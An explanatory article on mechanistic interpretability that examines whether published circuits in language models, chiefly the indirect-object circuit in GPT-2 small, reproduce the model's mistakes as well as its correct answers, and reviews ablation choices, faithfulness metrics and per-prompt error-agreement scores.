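# Do circuit explanations of language models account for their errors as well as their correct answers?

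## What a circuit is and what it is meant to explain

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by working out the computations inside it. In language models, much of this work involves looking for circuits. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers propose as the part that performs a particular task. They test the proposal by disabling the rest of the model and checking whether the circuit still performs the task.

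A circuit run without the rest of the model occasionally gets right what the full model gets wrong. The best-known circuit in a language model is in GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, and it handles sentences like "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to". The correct continuation is Sara, which the circuit ranks above Courtney, while the full model ranks Courtney higher. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026), which gives this example, found that many circuits reproduce the model's correct answers but not most of its mistakes.

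Whether that circuit is a good explanation of GPT-2 small depends on what it was meant to explain. The circuit contains a way of finding the right name, and the model also finds the right name on nearly all such sentences. But on this sentence, something else in the model tipped the result towards Courtney, and the circuit leaves that out.

### The parts of a transformer

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the design behind almost all current language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, describe each layer as an addition:

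new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Each component adds to the sum rather than overwriting it, so any later component can read what an earlier one wrote. A circuit diagram can therefore connect a component in layer 2 directly to one in layer 9.

The attention output comes from several attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another. At each position, a head computes a query and compares it with the keys at that position and every earlier one. The better a key matches the query, the more weight the head gives to that key's position and the more of its content (its value) the head copies. Researchers say that a head attends to a position when it gives that position a large weight. MLPs (multilayer perceptrons) are the feed-forward blocks that transform the vector at one position without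 using the vectors at other positions. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP, for a total of 144 heads.

At the last position, the model converts its final vector into logits, one raw score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. The difference between two logits determines the ratio of the two probabilities, so a difference of zero means the model gives both answers the same probability.

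### The indirect-object task

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), a group mostly at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, set out in *Interpretability in the Wild* to reverse-engineer how GPT-2 small performs one narrow grammatical task, indirect object identification (IOI). An example is completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". John, who appears twice, is the subject, and Mary is the indirect object and the correct answer. The researchers generated prompts from 15 sentence templates, filling in random names, places and objects.

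Their main measure was the logit difference, the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the subject's name. Over 100,000 prompts the mean was 3.56, a difference that makes the correct name about 35 times as probable as the subject's name. The model preferred the correct name on 99.3% of prompts. These figures compare only the two names. The model gave the correct name an average probability of 49%, with much of the remainder going to other words. A "model error" on this task therefore means that GPT-2 small ranked the subject's name above the correct name, regardless of what it would have written freely.

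Wang and colleagues proposed that the model follows a three-step algorithm:

1. Find the names in the sentence (Mary, John, John).
2. Discard the name that occurs twice.
3. Output the name that is left.

They then traced the algorithm to 26 attention heads in seven classes, each working at a particular position in the sentence. In the usual notation, 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, with both numbered from zero.

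| Class | Heads | Position where they work |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | The word after the subject's first mention |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | The subject's second mention |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | The subject's second mention |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | The end of the prompt |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | The end of the prompt |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | The end of the prompt |
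| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | The end of the prompt |

The circuit first detects the repeated name. At the second "John", the duplicate-token heads attend back to the first "John" and record its position. The induction heads get the same information indirectly. Previous-token heads have already recorded at "went" that the preceding word was "John", and the induction heads match this record to the second "John". At the end of the prompt, the S-inhibition heads (S for subject) read this information and write it into the queries of the name movers, which steers these heads away from John. The name movers then attend mostly to Mary and copy what they attend to, raising the logit of "Mary".

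Wang and colleagues tested this explanation with activation patching, which gives stronger evidence than a plausible reading of attention patterns. The method copies an internal value from one run of the model into another to see whether the output changes. In one experiment, they took the outputs of the four S-inhibition heads from sentences in which the two names had traded roles, and inserted them into runs on the original sentences. This was enough to move the mean logit difference from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model favored John almost as strongly as it had favored Mary.

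Two classes of heads fit the algorithm less neatly. The negative name movers lower the logit of whichever name they attend to, whereas the name movers raise it. Wang and colleagues speculated that this might make the model less confident and so reduce its training loss when it was wrong. They discovered the backup name movers by accident. When they disabled all three name movers at once, they expected the model to fail at the task, but the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads, which had contributed little before, took over the copying.

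### Running a circuit on its own

More formally, a circuit is a subgraph of the model, made up of selected nodes or edges. The nodes are the model's components, and the edges are the routes by which one component's output reaches another. Wang and colleagues selected heads at specified positions, which made up 1.1% of all combinations of head and position. Many later circuits are lists of edges instead.

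A transformer will not run with holes in it, so every discarded component still needs some output. Replacing the real output with something uninformative is called ablation. The crudest choice is zero. But zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may depend on the average output of earlier ones as a kind of constant offset. Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results. Most current work uses one of these replacements:

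- Mean ablation substitutes the component's average output over a set of prompts.
- Resample ablation substitutes its output on one other prompt.
- Optimal ablation, which Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, introduced, substitutes a constant chosen to make the ablated model's expected loss as small as possible.

The choice of prompts matters a good deal for mean and resample ablation. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences built from the same templates but with three different names, so that no name repeats. If they had averaged over ordinary IOI sentences, in which one name always occurs twice, the average would have kept the information that a name repeats, and the ablated heads would still have supplied part of the answer. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that mean and resample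 ablation delete whatever varies across the chosen prompts and keep whatever is constant. The ablation therefore helps to define the task. Under zero ablation, a circuit for IOI has to include the components that work out that a name should come next. Averages over the three-name sentences already contain that information, so the circuit only has to pick the name.

None of these replacements is neutral. An average can be a value that the component never produces. Rai and colleagues point out that if a head's outputs lie on a circle, their mean falls in the empty middle. Resampling avoids this by using a value from a real prompt, but it combines that value with a sentence it does not belong to. In either case, the components that stay in the circuit receive inputs they would not receive in the intact model. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this side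 effect context distortion. Any score therefore applies to a circuit together with the method used to ablate everything else.

### Faithfulness

The score is usually some version of faithfulness, meaning how closely the ablated model matches the full one. Wang and colleagues found that, under mean ablation, their 26-head circuit had a mean logit difference within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, so they reported that the circuit recovers 87% of the model's performance.

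That percentage is a plain ratio, and it has a weakness. A model with every candidate component ablated may still have a logit difference other than zero, and a circuit should get no credit for that. Later work therefore subtracts the score of the empty circuit. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, use this form:

F = (circuit score − empty-circuit score) / (model score − empty-circuit score)

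F is 0 when the circuit scores the same as the empty circuit, and 1 when it scores the same as the full model. It exceeds 1 when the circuit favours the correct answer by more than the model does. If the empty circuit in the IOI case had scored 0.5, the 87% would become (3.10 − 0.5) / (3.56 − 0.5), or about 85%.

When Wang and colleagues tested the original IOI circuit, they left all twelve MLPs running. In a separate test, they disabled every MLP after the first layer, and the model could not do the task. The 26-head circuit is therefore a claim about which attention heads matter, and it leaves much of the computation around them unexplained.

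The other feature concerns redundancy. If a model has two separate routes to the right answer and either is enough, a circuit containing only one of them can be perfectly faithful and still leave out half of the mechanism. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested for completeness, which requires the circuit and the model to keep behaving alike when the same heads are removed from both. Their circuit passed when they removed heads at random or a class at a time. When they searched for sets of heads that would make it fail, they found some for which the two logit differences differed by as much as 3.09, nearly the size of the whole effect. They reported that the circuit fails the hardest tests, so there was already good reason in 2022 not to treat the 26 heads as the whole mechanism.

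### Explaining a capability and explaining behaviour

A circuit might be meant to explain how a model is able to do a task (its capability) or what the model does on each input, including its mistakes (its behaviour). Wang and colleagues mostly sought to explain capability, and defined a faithful circuit as one that can perform the task as well as the whole model. Zhang and colleagues judge circuits by whether they explain behaviour, arguing that an account of how a model succeeds does not necessarily explain why it fails.

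In *"How does it work?" vs. "What are the laws?"*, the philosopher Robert Cummins (2000) drew this distinction for psychology. He argued that psychology mainly tries to explain capacities, such as seeing depth or learning a language, and that many of the regularities psychologists measure are incidental to them. He imagined two machines that multiply. One uses the method taught in school, and the other adds repeatedly, so the second takes twice as long over 24 × N as over 12 × N. Nobody would build a theory just to explain the timing, but an observer can use it to tell which method a machine uses. Cummins was writing about delays, but mistakes could plausibly serve the same purpose, because two mechanisms that both find the right name may go wrong on different sentences.

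In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) make a similar distinction for language models between competence, the computational capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions, and performance, how closely actual behaviour meets it. They note that every mechanistic explanation picks out some causes and assumes that others will not interfere, but sometimes they do. Small transformers trained on clock arithmetic can contain a correct general algorithm and still give wrong answers because memorised answers interfere with it. If something like that happened with Sara and Courtney, the circuit could be a correct account of how GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects, and "Courtney" could be the result of interference from elsewhere in the model.

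Researchers who want to support a claim about a capability, then, need to show that the circuit gets right answers when everything else is ablated, that damaging it damages the ability, and that its parts do what the account claims, as in the experiment with the S-inhibition heads. They do not need to show that it repeats the model's mistakes. Such an account can still predict some failures. The proposed algorithm looks for a repeated name, so Wang and colleagues guessed that repeating both names would confuse the model, and they added a sentence in which Mary appears again. GPT-2 small then preferred the wrong name on 23.4% of prompts, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated John instead, it did so on 0.4%. Wang and colleagues conceded that someone could have found these prompts without the circuit, and that they did not fully understand how the model processed them.

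A claim about behaviour requires comparing the circuit with the model on individual prompts. Wherever the model gives a wrong answer, the circuit must give the same one. The claim also requires evidence that the circuit reaches that answer by the same mechanism as the model, because simply nudging every output towards the subject's name can also produce wrong answers. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that researchers looking for mechanisms should map a model's edge cases and patterns of breakdown as well as measure its success, because these narrow down which algorithm the model could be using.

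Researchers have used the word "faithfulness" for both purposes. Mueller and colleagues criticize this and split the term into one measure that rewards components for improving performance and another that also counts components that make it worse. Comparing a circuit's answers with the model's own instead of the correct ones still doesn't settle whether the circuit explains the model's errors. Geng and colleagues made this comparison for the published IOI circuit on 100 test prompts, using resample ablation, and found 99.00% agreement. But at the error rate Wang and colleagues measured, GPT-2 small makes less than one mistake per 100 such prompts on average, so a circuit could miss every error and still score about 99%.

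## How circuit discovery and scoring favour correct answers

GPT-2 small makes few mistakes on the IOI task, so they have little effect on any overall score. On harder tasks, where models are wrong more often, researchers often remove the mistakes before they start. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes the workflow that many circuit studies follow. This workflow can leave out errors at every stage. Researchers choose a behaviour, collect prompts that elicit it, and pick a metric for how well the model performs the task. They then remove as many of the model's connections as they can while keeping the metric close to its original value.

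### Choosing the prompts

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for the circuits that four language models use for arithmetic problems such as 226 − 68. They kept only the prompts that the model completed correctly, to reduce noise and to make sure the circuit contained only components responsible for correct answers. Yet arithmetic would seem a good place to study mistakes, since Llama-3.1 8B, for example, got 12% of subtraction problems wrong in the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues.

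Their circuit for Llama 3 8B had a faithfulness of 0.96, and they concluded that it accounts for 96% of the model's performance. The test set contained only prompts that the model answered correctly, so the circuit would have scored 0.96 however badly it reproduced the model's errors.

Filtering out prompts that the model answers incorrectly makes sense for a study of capability. When a model gets a sum wrong, the mechanism that usually produces right answers may have played little part, so including the prompt could add irrelevant components to the circuit. But the resulting circuit then describes only how the model gets sums right, which is narrower than how it does arithmetic.

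Some filters also remove prompts that the model only narrowly gets right. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) used a task in which GPT-2 small has to name a category, such as completing "diamonds, and other" with "gems". The task is hard for such a small model, so they kept only the 198 prompts on which the probability of the correct categories exceeded that of the incorrect ones by at least 0.1.

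Mueller and colleagues keep examples the model gets wrong in the part of their benchmark that tests circuits. The other part tests methods for locating a single variable inside a model, such as the carried 1 in an addition, and there they drop all such examples. They suggest that future versions could try to explain failures too.

In the original IOI study, Wang and colleagues defined faithfulness as an average over all IOI prompts, including the 0.7% that GPT-2 small gets wrong. The circuit's poor record on errors must therefore have some cause other than filtering out wrong answers.

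### Scoring towards the correct answer

The usual score on IOI is the logit difference. Any component that pushes the model towards the subject's name lowers this score, so removing that component raises the score.

The effect appeared when Wang and colleagues compared their 26-head circuit with a simpler one that had no negative or backup name movers and fewer of the heads that detect the repeated name. The simpler circuit's mean logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, while the 26-head circuit's was 0.46 away. The simpler circuit therefore scored better on faithfulness, but they preferred the larger one because it did better on some of their completeness tests.

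An automated search has no such second check unless someone builds one in. When Conmy and colleagues ran their search on IOI with the logit difference as its target, it didn't recover the negative name movers. They warned that methods which optimise a single metric will systematically miss components that harm performance. The negative name movers may not cause GPT-2 small's mistakes, but a component that did would also lower the logit difference, so the search could miss it for the same reason.

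Researchers choose which answer counts as "correct". Hanna and colleagues included a gender-bias task with prompts like "The nurse said that", for which the score is the logit of "she" minus the logit of "he", so a circuit scores well by reproducing the stereotype. Researchers can therefore study a failure with the standard tools by making it the target, but they have to know about it in advance, and it has to be regular enough to fill a dataset. GPT-2 small's occasional errors on IOI don't meet either condition.

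### Averaging over prompts

Suppose that a model has a logit difference of +3.6 on 99 prompts and −0.5 on one, which it therefore gets wrong. Circuit A gives +3.4 on all 100 prompts. Circuit B gives +3.4 on the first 99 and −0.5 on the last, so it chooses the same answer as the model every time. If the empty circuit scores zero, faithfulness is the circuit's mean divided by the model's:

| | 99 prompts | Remaining prompt | Mean | Faithfulness |
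|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | +3.6 | −0.5 | 3.559 | 1 |
| Circuit A | +3.4 | +3.4 | 3.400 | 0.955 |
| Circuit B | +3.4 | −0.5 | 3.361 | 0.944 |

Circuit A does not reproduce the model's only error, yet it scores higher than circuit B. Both circuits perform slightly worse than the model on the 99 ordinary prompts, but circuit A offsets some of this shortfall by answering correctly where the model is wrong.

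One possible fix is to calculate the ratio for each prompt and then average the ratios. Circuit A would then score about 87% and circuit B about 94%, which ranks them correctly. But the ratio is unstable when the model's logit difference is close to zero. If the difference on the last prompt were −0.05, circuit A's score would fall to about 26%, and at +0.05 it would rise to about 162%. Miller and colleagues calculated the IOI circuit's faithfulness both ways and found some prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent. Calculating the ratio for each prompt first also gave substantially higher averages.

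Mueller and colleagues gave formulas for the two measures into which they split faithfulness. Let k be the share of the model's edges that a circuit may contain, C(k) the circuit that a method finds at that size, and F its faithfulness. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) and the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) are

CPR = ∫₀¹ F(C(k)) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − F(C(k))| dk

They measure F at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and estimate the areas from those points. Using many sizes prevents a method from looking good only because someone picked a size that favours it.

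Higher CPR is better, and a circuit can raise it by favouring the correct answer more than the model does. The best CMD is 0, and it penalises overshooting the model as much as undershooting it. If F were 1.2 at every size, CPR would be 1.2 and CMD would be 0.2. Discarding the negative name movers can therefore improve CPR and worsen CMD. Mueller and colleagues recommend CMD for explaining the full algorithm behind a behaviour, including unwanted behaviour.

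CMD is the better choice for studying errors, but it still doesn't test individual answers. It takes the absolute value only after averaging over prompts, so if a circuit's output is too high on one prompt and too low on another, the differences can cancel out. In the example above, circuit A is 0.045 from a perfect score and circuit B is 0.056 away, so CMD would also favour circuit A, which misses the error. On IOI in GPT-2 small, one of the best methods in the benchmark had a CMD of 0.03, compared with 0.75 for random circuits. This is strong evidence that the method finds edges that matter for the task, but its circuits could still miss all of the model's mistakes.

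### Searching for a circuit

Researchers can avoid labelling a correct answer altogether by comparing the circuit's whole output with the model's. The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If p(t) is the probability that the model gives to token t and q(t) is the circuit's probability, then

KL = Σ p(t) log(p(t) / q(t))

with the sum running over the whole vocabulary. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical. If the model prefers Courtney, a circuit that prefers Sara pays a penalty, even though Sara is correct.

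Three well-known search methods can use this measure. ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), which Conmy and colleagues introduced, starts with the whole model and works back from the output. At each component, it cuts each incoming edge in turn by replacing its signal with the one from a corrupted prompt. If the average KL divergence rises by less than a chosen threshold, the edge stays cut.

GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, so testing them one at a time is slow, and larger models have many more. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of every edge at once. For each edge, it multiplies the difference between the normal and corrupted signals by a gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in that signal. Plain EAP can't use KL divergence because it calculates the gradient in the unmodified model, where the divergence is at its minimum of zero and its gradient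 is therefore zero. EAP-IG, the version by Hanna and colleagues, averages gradients at several points (usually five) between the corrupted input and the normal one.

EAP-IG then builds a circuit from the edges with the largest estimated effects, whether positive or negative. Hanna and colleagues noted that choosing only the most positive edges would produce a circuit that performs better but leaves out components that matter because they hurt performance.

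Edge Pruning, which Adithya Bhaskar and colleagues developed in 2024, learns which edges to keep. Methods of this type give each edge an adjustable weight, and a lower weight ablates the edge more. Training adjusts the weights to keep the KL divergence low with as few edges as possible. In a final step, each weight determines whether its edge is kept or dropped.

KL divergence removes the incentive to be right, and it is more sensitive to a missed error than the logit difference is. Counting only the two names, circuit A's divergence from the model would be about 1.49 on the error and less than 0.001 on each of the other prompts. But the search minimises the average over all the prompts, which is only about 0.015.

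How much this matters depends on how the search decides which edges to cut. ACDC cuts an edge if doing so raises the average divergence by less than a threshold, which was 0.003 in the IOI tests by Zhang and colleagues. Suppose that errors make up 1% of prompts, and that cutting one edge adds 0.2 to the divergence on every error and nothing on the other prompts. The average rises by only 0.002, so ACDC cuts the edge. Cutting another edge might add just 0.004 on each of the other prompts, but the average would rise by nearly 0.004, so ACDC would keep it. If an error depends on several edges like the first, ACDC can remove them one after another.

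KL divergence also depends on the rest of the vocabulary, which gets about half of the probability on IOI. A circuit can reduce its KL divergence by getting closer to the model's probability for "the" or "them", without changing which of the two names it ranks higher.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether circuits reproduce few of the model's errors because errors are rare. Of the 13,000 prompts they set aside for finding IOI circuits, the model got 135 wrong. In a follow-up with ACDC, they gave errors half the total weight in the KL average. The circuits then gave the same wrong answer as the model on 37.0% of errors, up from 9.3%, but their agreement with the model on prompts it got right fell from 98.7% to 91.0%.

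Frequency is therefore part of the explanation, but the reweighted circuits still missed nearly two-thirds of the errors. At the model's natural error rate of about 0.9%, they would reproduce roughly 24 more errors per 10,000 prompts than the original circuits, but 760 fewer correct answers, so a researcher judging circuits by overall agreement would reject them.

### Earlier warnings about average scores

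Doubts about faithfulness go back to the IOI study, where the circuit failed the hardest completeness tests. In those tests, Wang and colleagues removed sets of heads that usually mixed several classes and had no obvious interpretation. The tests showed that the circuit lacked parts of the mechanism, but they compared mean logit differences, which mistakes barely affect.

In 2024, Miller and colleagues showed how much the score of the same IOI circuit depends on the details of the experiment. Ablating individual edges instead of whole heads, at the word positions the circuit specifies, pushed the median score well above 100%, although this is arguably a closer test of the circuit as described. Scores were lower with resample ablation than with mean ablation, and lower when every word position was ablated. They were higher when the subject's name came first in the sentence.

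Scores also varied widely between prompts under a single method, and the middle half spanned as much as 50 percentage points. The average can be respectable even if the circuit is much too confident on some prompts and fails on others. Miller and colleagues therefore encouraged researchers to look at the worst case as well as the average.

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, did this for three published circuits. For IOI, they combined 1,000 prompts with 1,000 replacement prompts for resample ablation, which gave a million pairs, and measured the KL divergence between circuit and model on each. The mean was 5.15 and the maximum 14.64. This was a harsh test, because the replacement prompt could mention a different object and place. When they matched the object and place, the mean fell to 0.59, but the worst pair still had a divergence of 8.83, more than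 15 standard deviations above the mean.

The circuit for completing "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year did better. Its highest divergence with matched prompts was 0.60, and even in the ten worst cases its top prediction was a valid year. The IOI circuit did especially badly when the object was a kiss or a necklace, although according to the published account of the circuit, the object shouldn't matter. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso speculated that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts.

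However, worst-case testing finds a different kind of failure from the one involving Sara and Courtney. GPT-2 small gave the correct name in all 20 of the worst IOI cases that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso listed (ten for each version of the test), but in the ten with matched prompts, the circuit wrongly repeated the subject's name.

KL divergence tends to be highest when the model is confident and the circuit disagrees. A model that gets a prompt wrong by a small margin is not very confident, so the divergence is limited if the circuit fails to reproduce the error. In the worked example, that divergence is about 1.49, calculated over the two names alone. In the matched test, 5% of pairs had a divergence above 1.65, so a researcher who starts with the worst cases could easily stop before reaching this error.

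### Choosing the worse of two circuits

A score that misses some flaws in a circuit can still be useful for picking the better of two circuits. Geng and colleagues tested this in 2026 by running four discovery methods on four tasks, including IOI, in pretrained language models, with up to 30 distinct circuits for each combination of method and task. All the circuits for a given task were the same size as the published one, so no circuit could score higher just by keeping more of the model.

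They then compared the circuits in pairs. Faithfulness was the average KL divergence from the model on 100 validation prompts, with lower divergence counting as better. On another 100 prompts, they measured how often each circuit gave the same answer as the model, including when the model was wrong. (For the task with years, they counted valid answers instead.) They called a pair misranked if faithfulness favoured the circuit that did worse on the second measure. With resample ablation, the results were:

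| Discovery method | Misranked pairs | Average loss from following the score |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.82 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.10 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.87 points |
| Edge-SP (a learned mask) | 13.2% | 1.96 points |

The misranking rates are high, but the losses are small. Some of these reversals could be sampling noise, since one percentage point is a single prompt in a test set of 100. Other ablation methods gave worse results. With zero ablation, faithfulness misranked 42.9% of the Edge-SP pairs, with an average loss of 11.75 points. Switching from KL divergence to logit difference or probability difference didn't help much, since all three misranked 16% to 18% of pairs under resample ablation.

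Geng and colleagues suspected context distortion, meaning that one circuit might work better than another with the artificial inputs that ablation creates. To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs in which the gap was at least half a point and the misranking also appeared on held-out prompts. They left both circuits unchanged but restored some of the ablated signals to the values the intact model computes on the same prompt, trying up to 50 combinations for each pair. In 96 of the 100 cases, they found a combination that reversed the ranking on both sets of prompts. Restoring about 5% of the groups of ablated connections was enough in 60 of those cases.

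This is good evidence that the artificial inputs can produce a wrong ranking, but weaker evidence of how often they are the main cause, because the researchers selected the cases and searched for a restoration that worked. They also acknowledge that a restored signal may give the circuit information it couldn't have computed itself.

The experiment reveals little about model errors on IOI. At the error rate Zhang and colleagues measured, about 41% of random sets of 100 prompts would contain no errors. Geng and colleagues also used a single sentence template, whose error rate may differ. Almost all the disagreements they measured on IOI must therefore come from prompts GPT-2 small gets right. The small model they used for another task, completing the documentation of a Python function, makes far more errors. It got about 35% of such prompts wrong in the tests by Zhang and colleagues. But a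 single agreement figure combines those errors with the correct answers, so two circuits with the same figure could differ completely in which of the model's mistakes they reproduce.

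## How to test a circuit separately on correct and incorrect answers

Zhang and colleagues separate the two kinds of agreement by sorting the prompts before they test any circuit. Their procedure needs only the model, a circuit and a set of prompts with known answers, so researchers can also apply it to published circuits.

### The procedure

1. Fix the candidate answers for each prompt. The list must include the correct answer, and every candidate must be a single token.
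2. Run the full model on each prompt and record its choice, which is the candidate with the highest logit. Decide beforehand how to settle ties.
3. Put the prompts that the model gets right in one group and its errors in another.
4. Run the circuit on both groups, with everything outside it ablated, and record its choice from the same candidates.
5. Count how often the circuit's choice matches the model's choice in each group.

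The candidates are the two names in the sentence for IOI, 14 argument names for the Python documentation task (docstring), the option letters for multiple-choice science questions, and the whole numbers from 0 to 99 for subtraction.

The prompts are split into correct and incorrect answers only once, so every circuit is tested on the same two groups, regardless of its size or the ablation method. The test prompts must not include any that were used to find the circuit or to supply values for ablation.

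The last step compares the circuit's output with the model's output rather than with the answer key. If GPT-2 small wrongly predicts Courtney and the circuit predicts the correct name, Sara, the result counts as a mismatch.

Let y be the correct answer, m the model's choice and c the circuit's choice. P(a | b) means the share of prompts satisfying b that also satisfy a. The three main scores are

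Correct agreement: A_ok = P(c = m | m = y)

Error agreement: A_err = P(c = m | m ≠ y)

Agreement gap: Δ = A_ok − A_err

If there are more than two candidates, a circuit can fail to reproduce an error in two ways. It can give the correct answer, or it can give a wrong answer that differs from the model's. Zhang and colleagues propose a fourth score to tell these apart, the share of model errors on which the circuit is also wrong:

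B_err = P(c ≠ y | m ≠ y)

Suppose a model gets 100 four-option questions wrong. On these questions, a circuit gives the model's wrong answer 55 times, the correct answer 30 times and a different wrong answer 15 times. Then A_err is 55% and B_err is 70%. The circuit is correct on 1 − B_err = 30% of the model's errors and gives a different wrong answer on B_err − A_err = 15%.

If a circuit is usually right where the model is wrong, it has probably left out whatever misled the model. If it usually gives a different wrong answer from the model's, the ablation may have damaged the computation it was supposed to isolate. With only two candidate answers, there is just one wrong answer, so B_err always equals A_err.

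### An example with 884 errors

Zhang and colleagues generated 100,000 IOI test prompts, and GPT-2 small chose the subject's name on 884 of them. Under mean ablation, the 26-head circuit had a correct agreement of 99.5% and an error agreement of 15.2%. The counts and scores below are calculated from those percentages and do not appear in the paper.

| | Circuit chooses the correct name | Circuit chooses the subject's name | Total |
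|---|---|---|---|
| Model chooses the correct name | 98,620 | 496 | 99,116 |
| Model chooses the subject's name | 750 | 134 | 884 |
| Total | 99,370 | 630 | 100,000 |

The circuit and the model agree on about 98.8% of prompts: 98,620 that both get right and 134 that both get wrong. But a rule that always gives the correct name would agree with the model on 99.1%, even though it reproduces none of the model's errors and explains nothing about GPT-2 small. The circuit also wrongly chooses the subject's name on 630 prompts, and the model gets 496 of those right.

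Psychologists and vision researchers have a standard correction for this problem. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, wanted to know whether image-recognition networks and people make mistakes on the same pictures. Two observers who are each right 95% of the time will agree on about 90% of pictures even if their mistakes are unrelated, because both are usually right. Geirhos and colleagues therefore used Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance. They call the result error consistency:

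κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies, the expected agreement is p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

In the IOI example, the model's accuracy is 0.99116 and the circuit's is 0.9937, so the expected agreement is about 0.98497. The observed agreement is 0.98755, which gives

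κ = (0.98755 − 0.98497) / (1 − 0.98497) ≈ 0.17

For the rule that always gives the correct name, observed and expected agreement are both 0.99116, so kappa is 0. The circuit therefore scores higher than the rule on kappa but lower on overall agreement.

Kappa has drawbacks as a replacement for the two separate scores. Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, proved that kappa is 0 whenever exactly one of the two observers is always right, however many mistakes the other makes. If both are always right, it is undefined. A difference in accuracy also limits how high kappa can go. The circuit gives 630 wrong answers and the model 884, so kappa can be at most about 0.83 here.

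Kappa also changes with the proportion of errors in the test set. If errors made up half the prompts and the circuit's two agreement rates stayed the same, it would be 0.15 instead of 0.17. At 8% errors it would be 0.23. A_ok and A_err don't depend on this proportion, which makes them easier to compare between tasks.

With two candidates, a simpler check is to add A_ok and A_err. A rule that ignores the prompt and picks the subject's name with fixed probability q has A_ok = 1 − q and A_err = q, so its scores always add up to 100%. The circuit's scores add up to 114.7%. A random rule that agreed with the model as often as the circuit does on correct answers would reproduce only 0.5% of the model's errors. The circuit reproduces 15.2% of them, so it does far better than chance but still misses most errors.

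The gap is not enough by itself. A coin flip has an A_ok and an A_err of 50%, so its gap is zero. A researcher could close any circuit's gap by damaging the circuit until it was no better than a coin flip.

### Ruling out other explanations

Low error agreement might have causes largely unrelated to a missing mechanism. Zhang and colleagues used several controls to test for these causes.

Chance is one such cause, especially when errors are rare. A random sample of 10,884 IOI prompts would contain only about 96 errors, so an error agreement near 15% would be uncertain by about 7 percentage points either way. Zhang and colleagues instead ran the full model on all 100,000 prompts, kept all 884 errors, and added 10,000 prompts the model got right. This reduces the uncertainty to about 2.4 points, and they only had to run each circuit on 10,884 prompts.

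Oversampling the errors distorts any average over the whole set unless you weight the prompts. Each of the 10,000 correct prompts must count about 9.9 times because it also represents correct prompts that were left out. Without weights, the circuit's overall agreement would appear to be 92.7% instead of 98.8%.

Zhang and colleagues then calculated bootstrap intervals by drawing 10,000 new samples from the test results, with replacement, and measuring how much the score varied between them. They sampled correct prompts and errors separately, so that every sample contained the same number of each. For the 26-head circuit, the 95% interval for the gap ran from 82.0 to 86.6 points, so an unlucky choice of test prompts can't explain the gap. But the intervals treat each circuit as fixed, so they don't measure how much the result would change if someone repeated the circuit search.

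Small margins are another possible cause. The margin is the difference between the model's two highest candidate logits, and it is often small for errors. If Courtney's logit is highest by only 0.1, a slight inaccuracy in the circuit could reverse the choice, but the same inaccuracy would not reverse a correct answer with a margin of 4. Zhang and colleagues therefore paired errors with correctly answered prompts whose margins differed from theirs by no more than 0.1, and compared agreement on the pairs. They found matches for 805 of the 884 IOI errors.

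Matching correct and incorrect answers by margin helps to distinguish an imprecise circuit from one biased towards the correct answer. Suppose the model prefers the wrong name by 0.4 on one prompt and the correct name by 0.4 on another. Random inaccuracies of about 0.5 would reverse both choices equally often, so the gap in agreement between correct answers and errors would vanish after matching. A circuit that always adds 0.5 to the correct name would reverse only the first choice, so the gap would remain. For the 26-head circuit, matching reduced agreement on correct answers to 94.9%, but agreement on errors was still only 14.8%. Narrow margins therefore explain little of this circuit's gap.

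Matching works less well when few correct prompts have comparable margins. On subtraction, Zhang and colleagues could match only 20 of 56 errors, and those 20 may not be typical of the rest.

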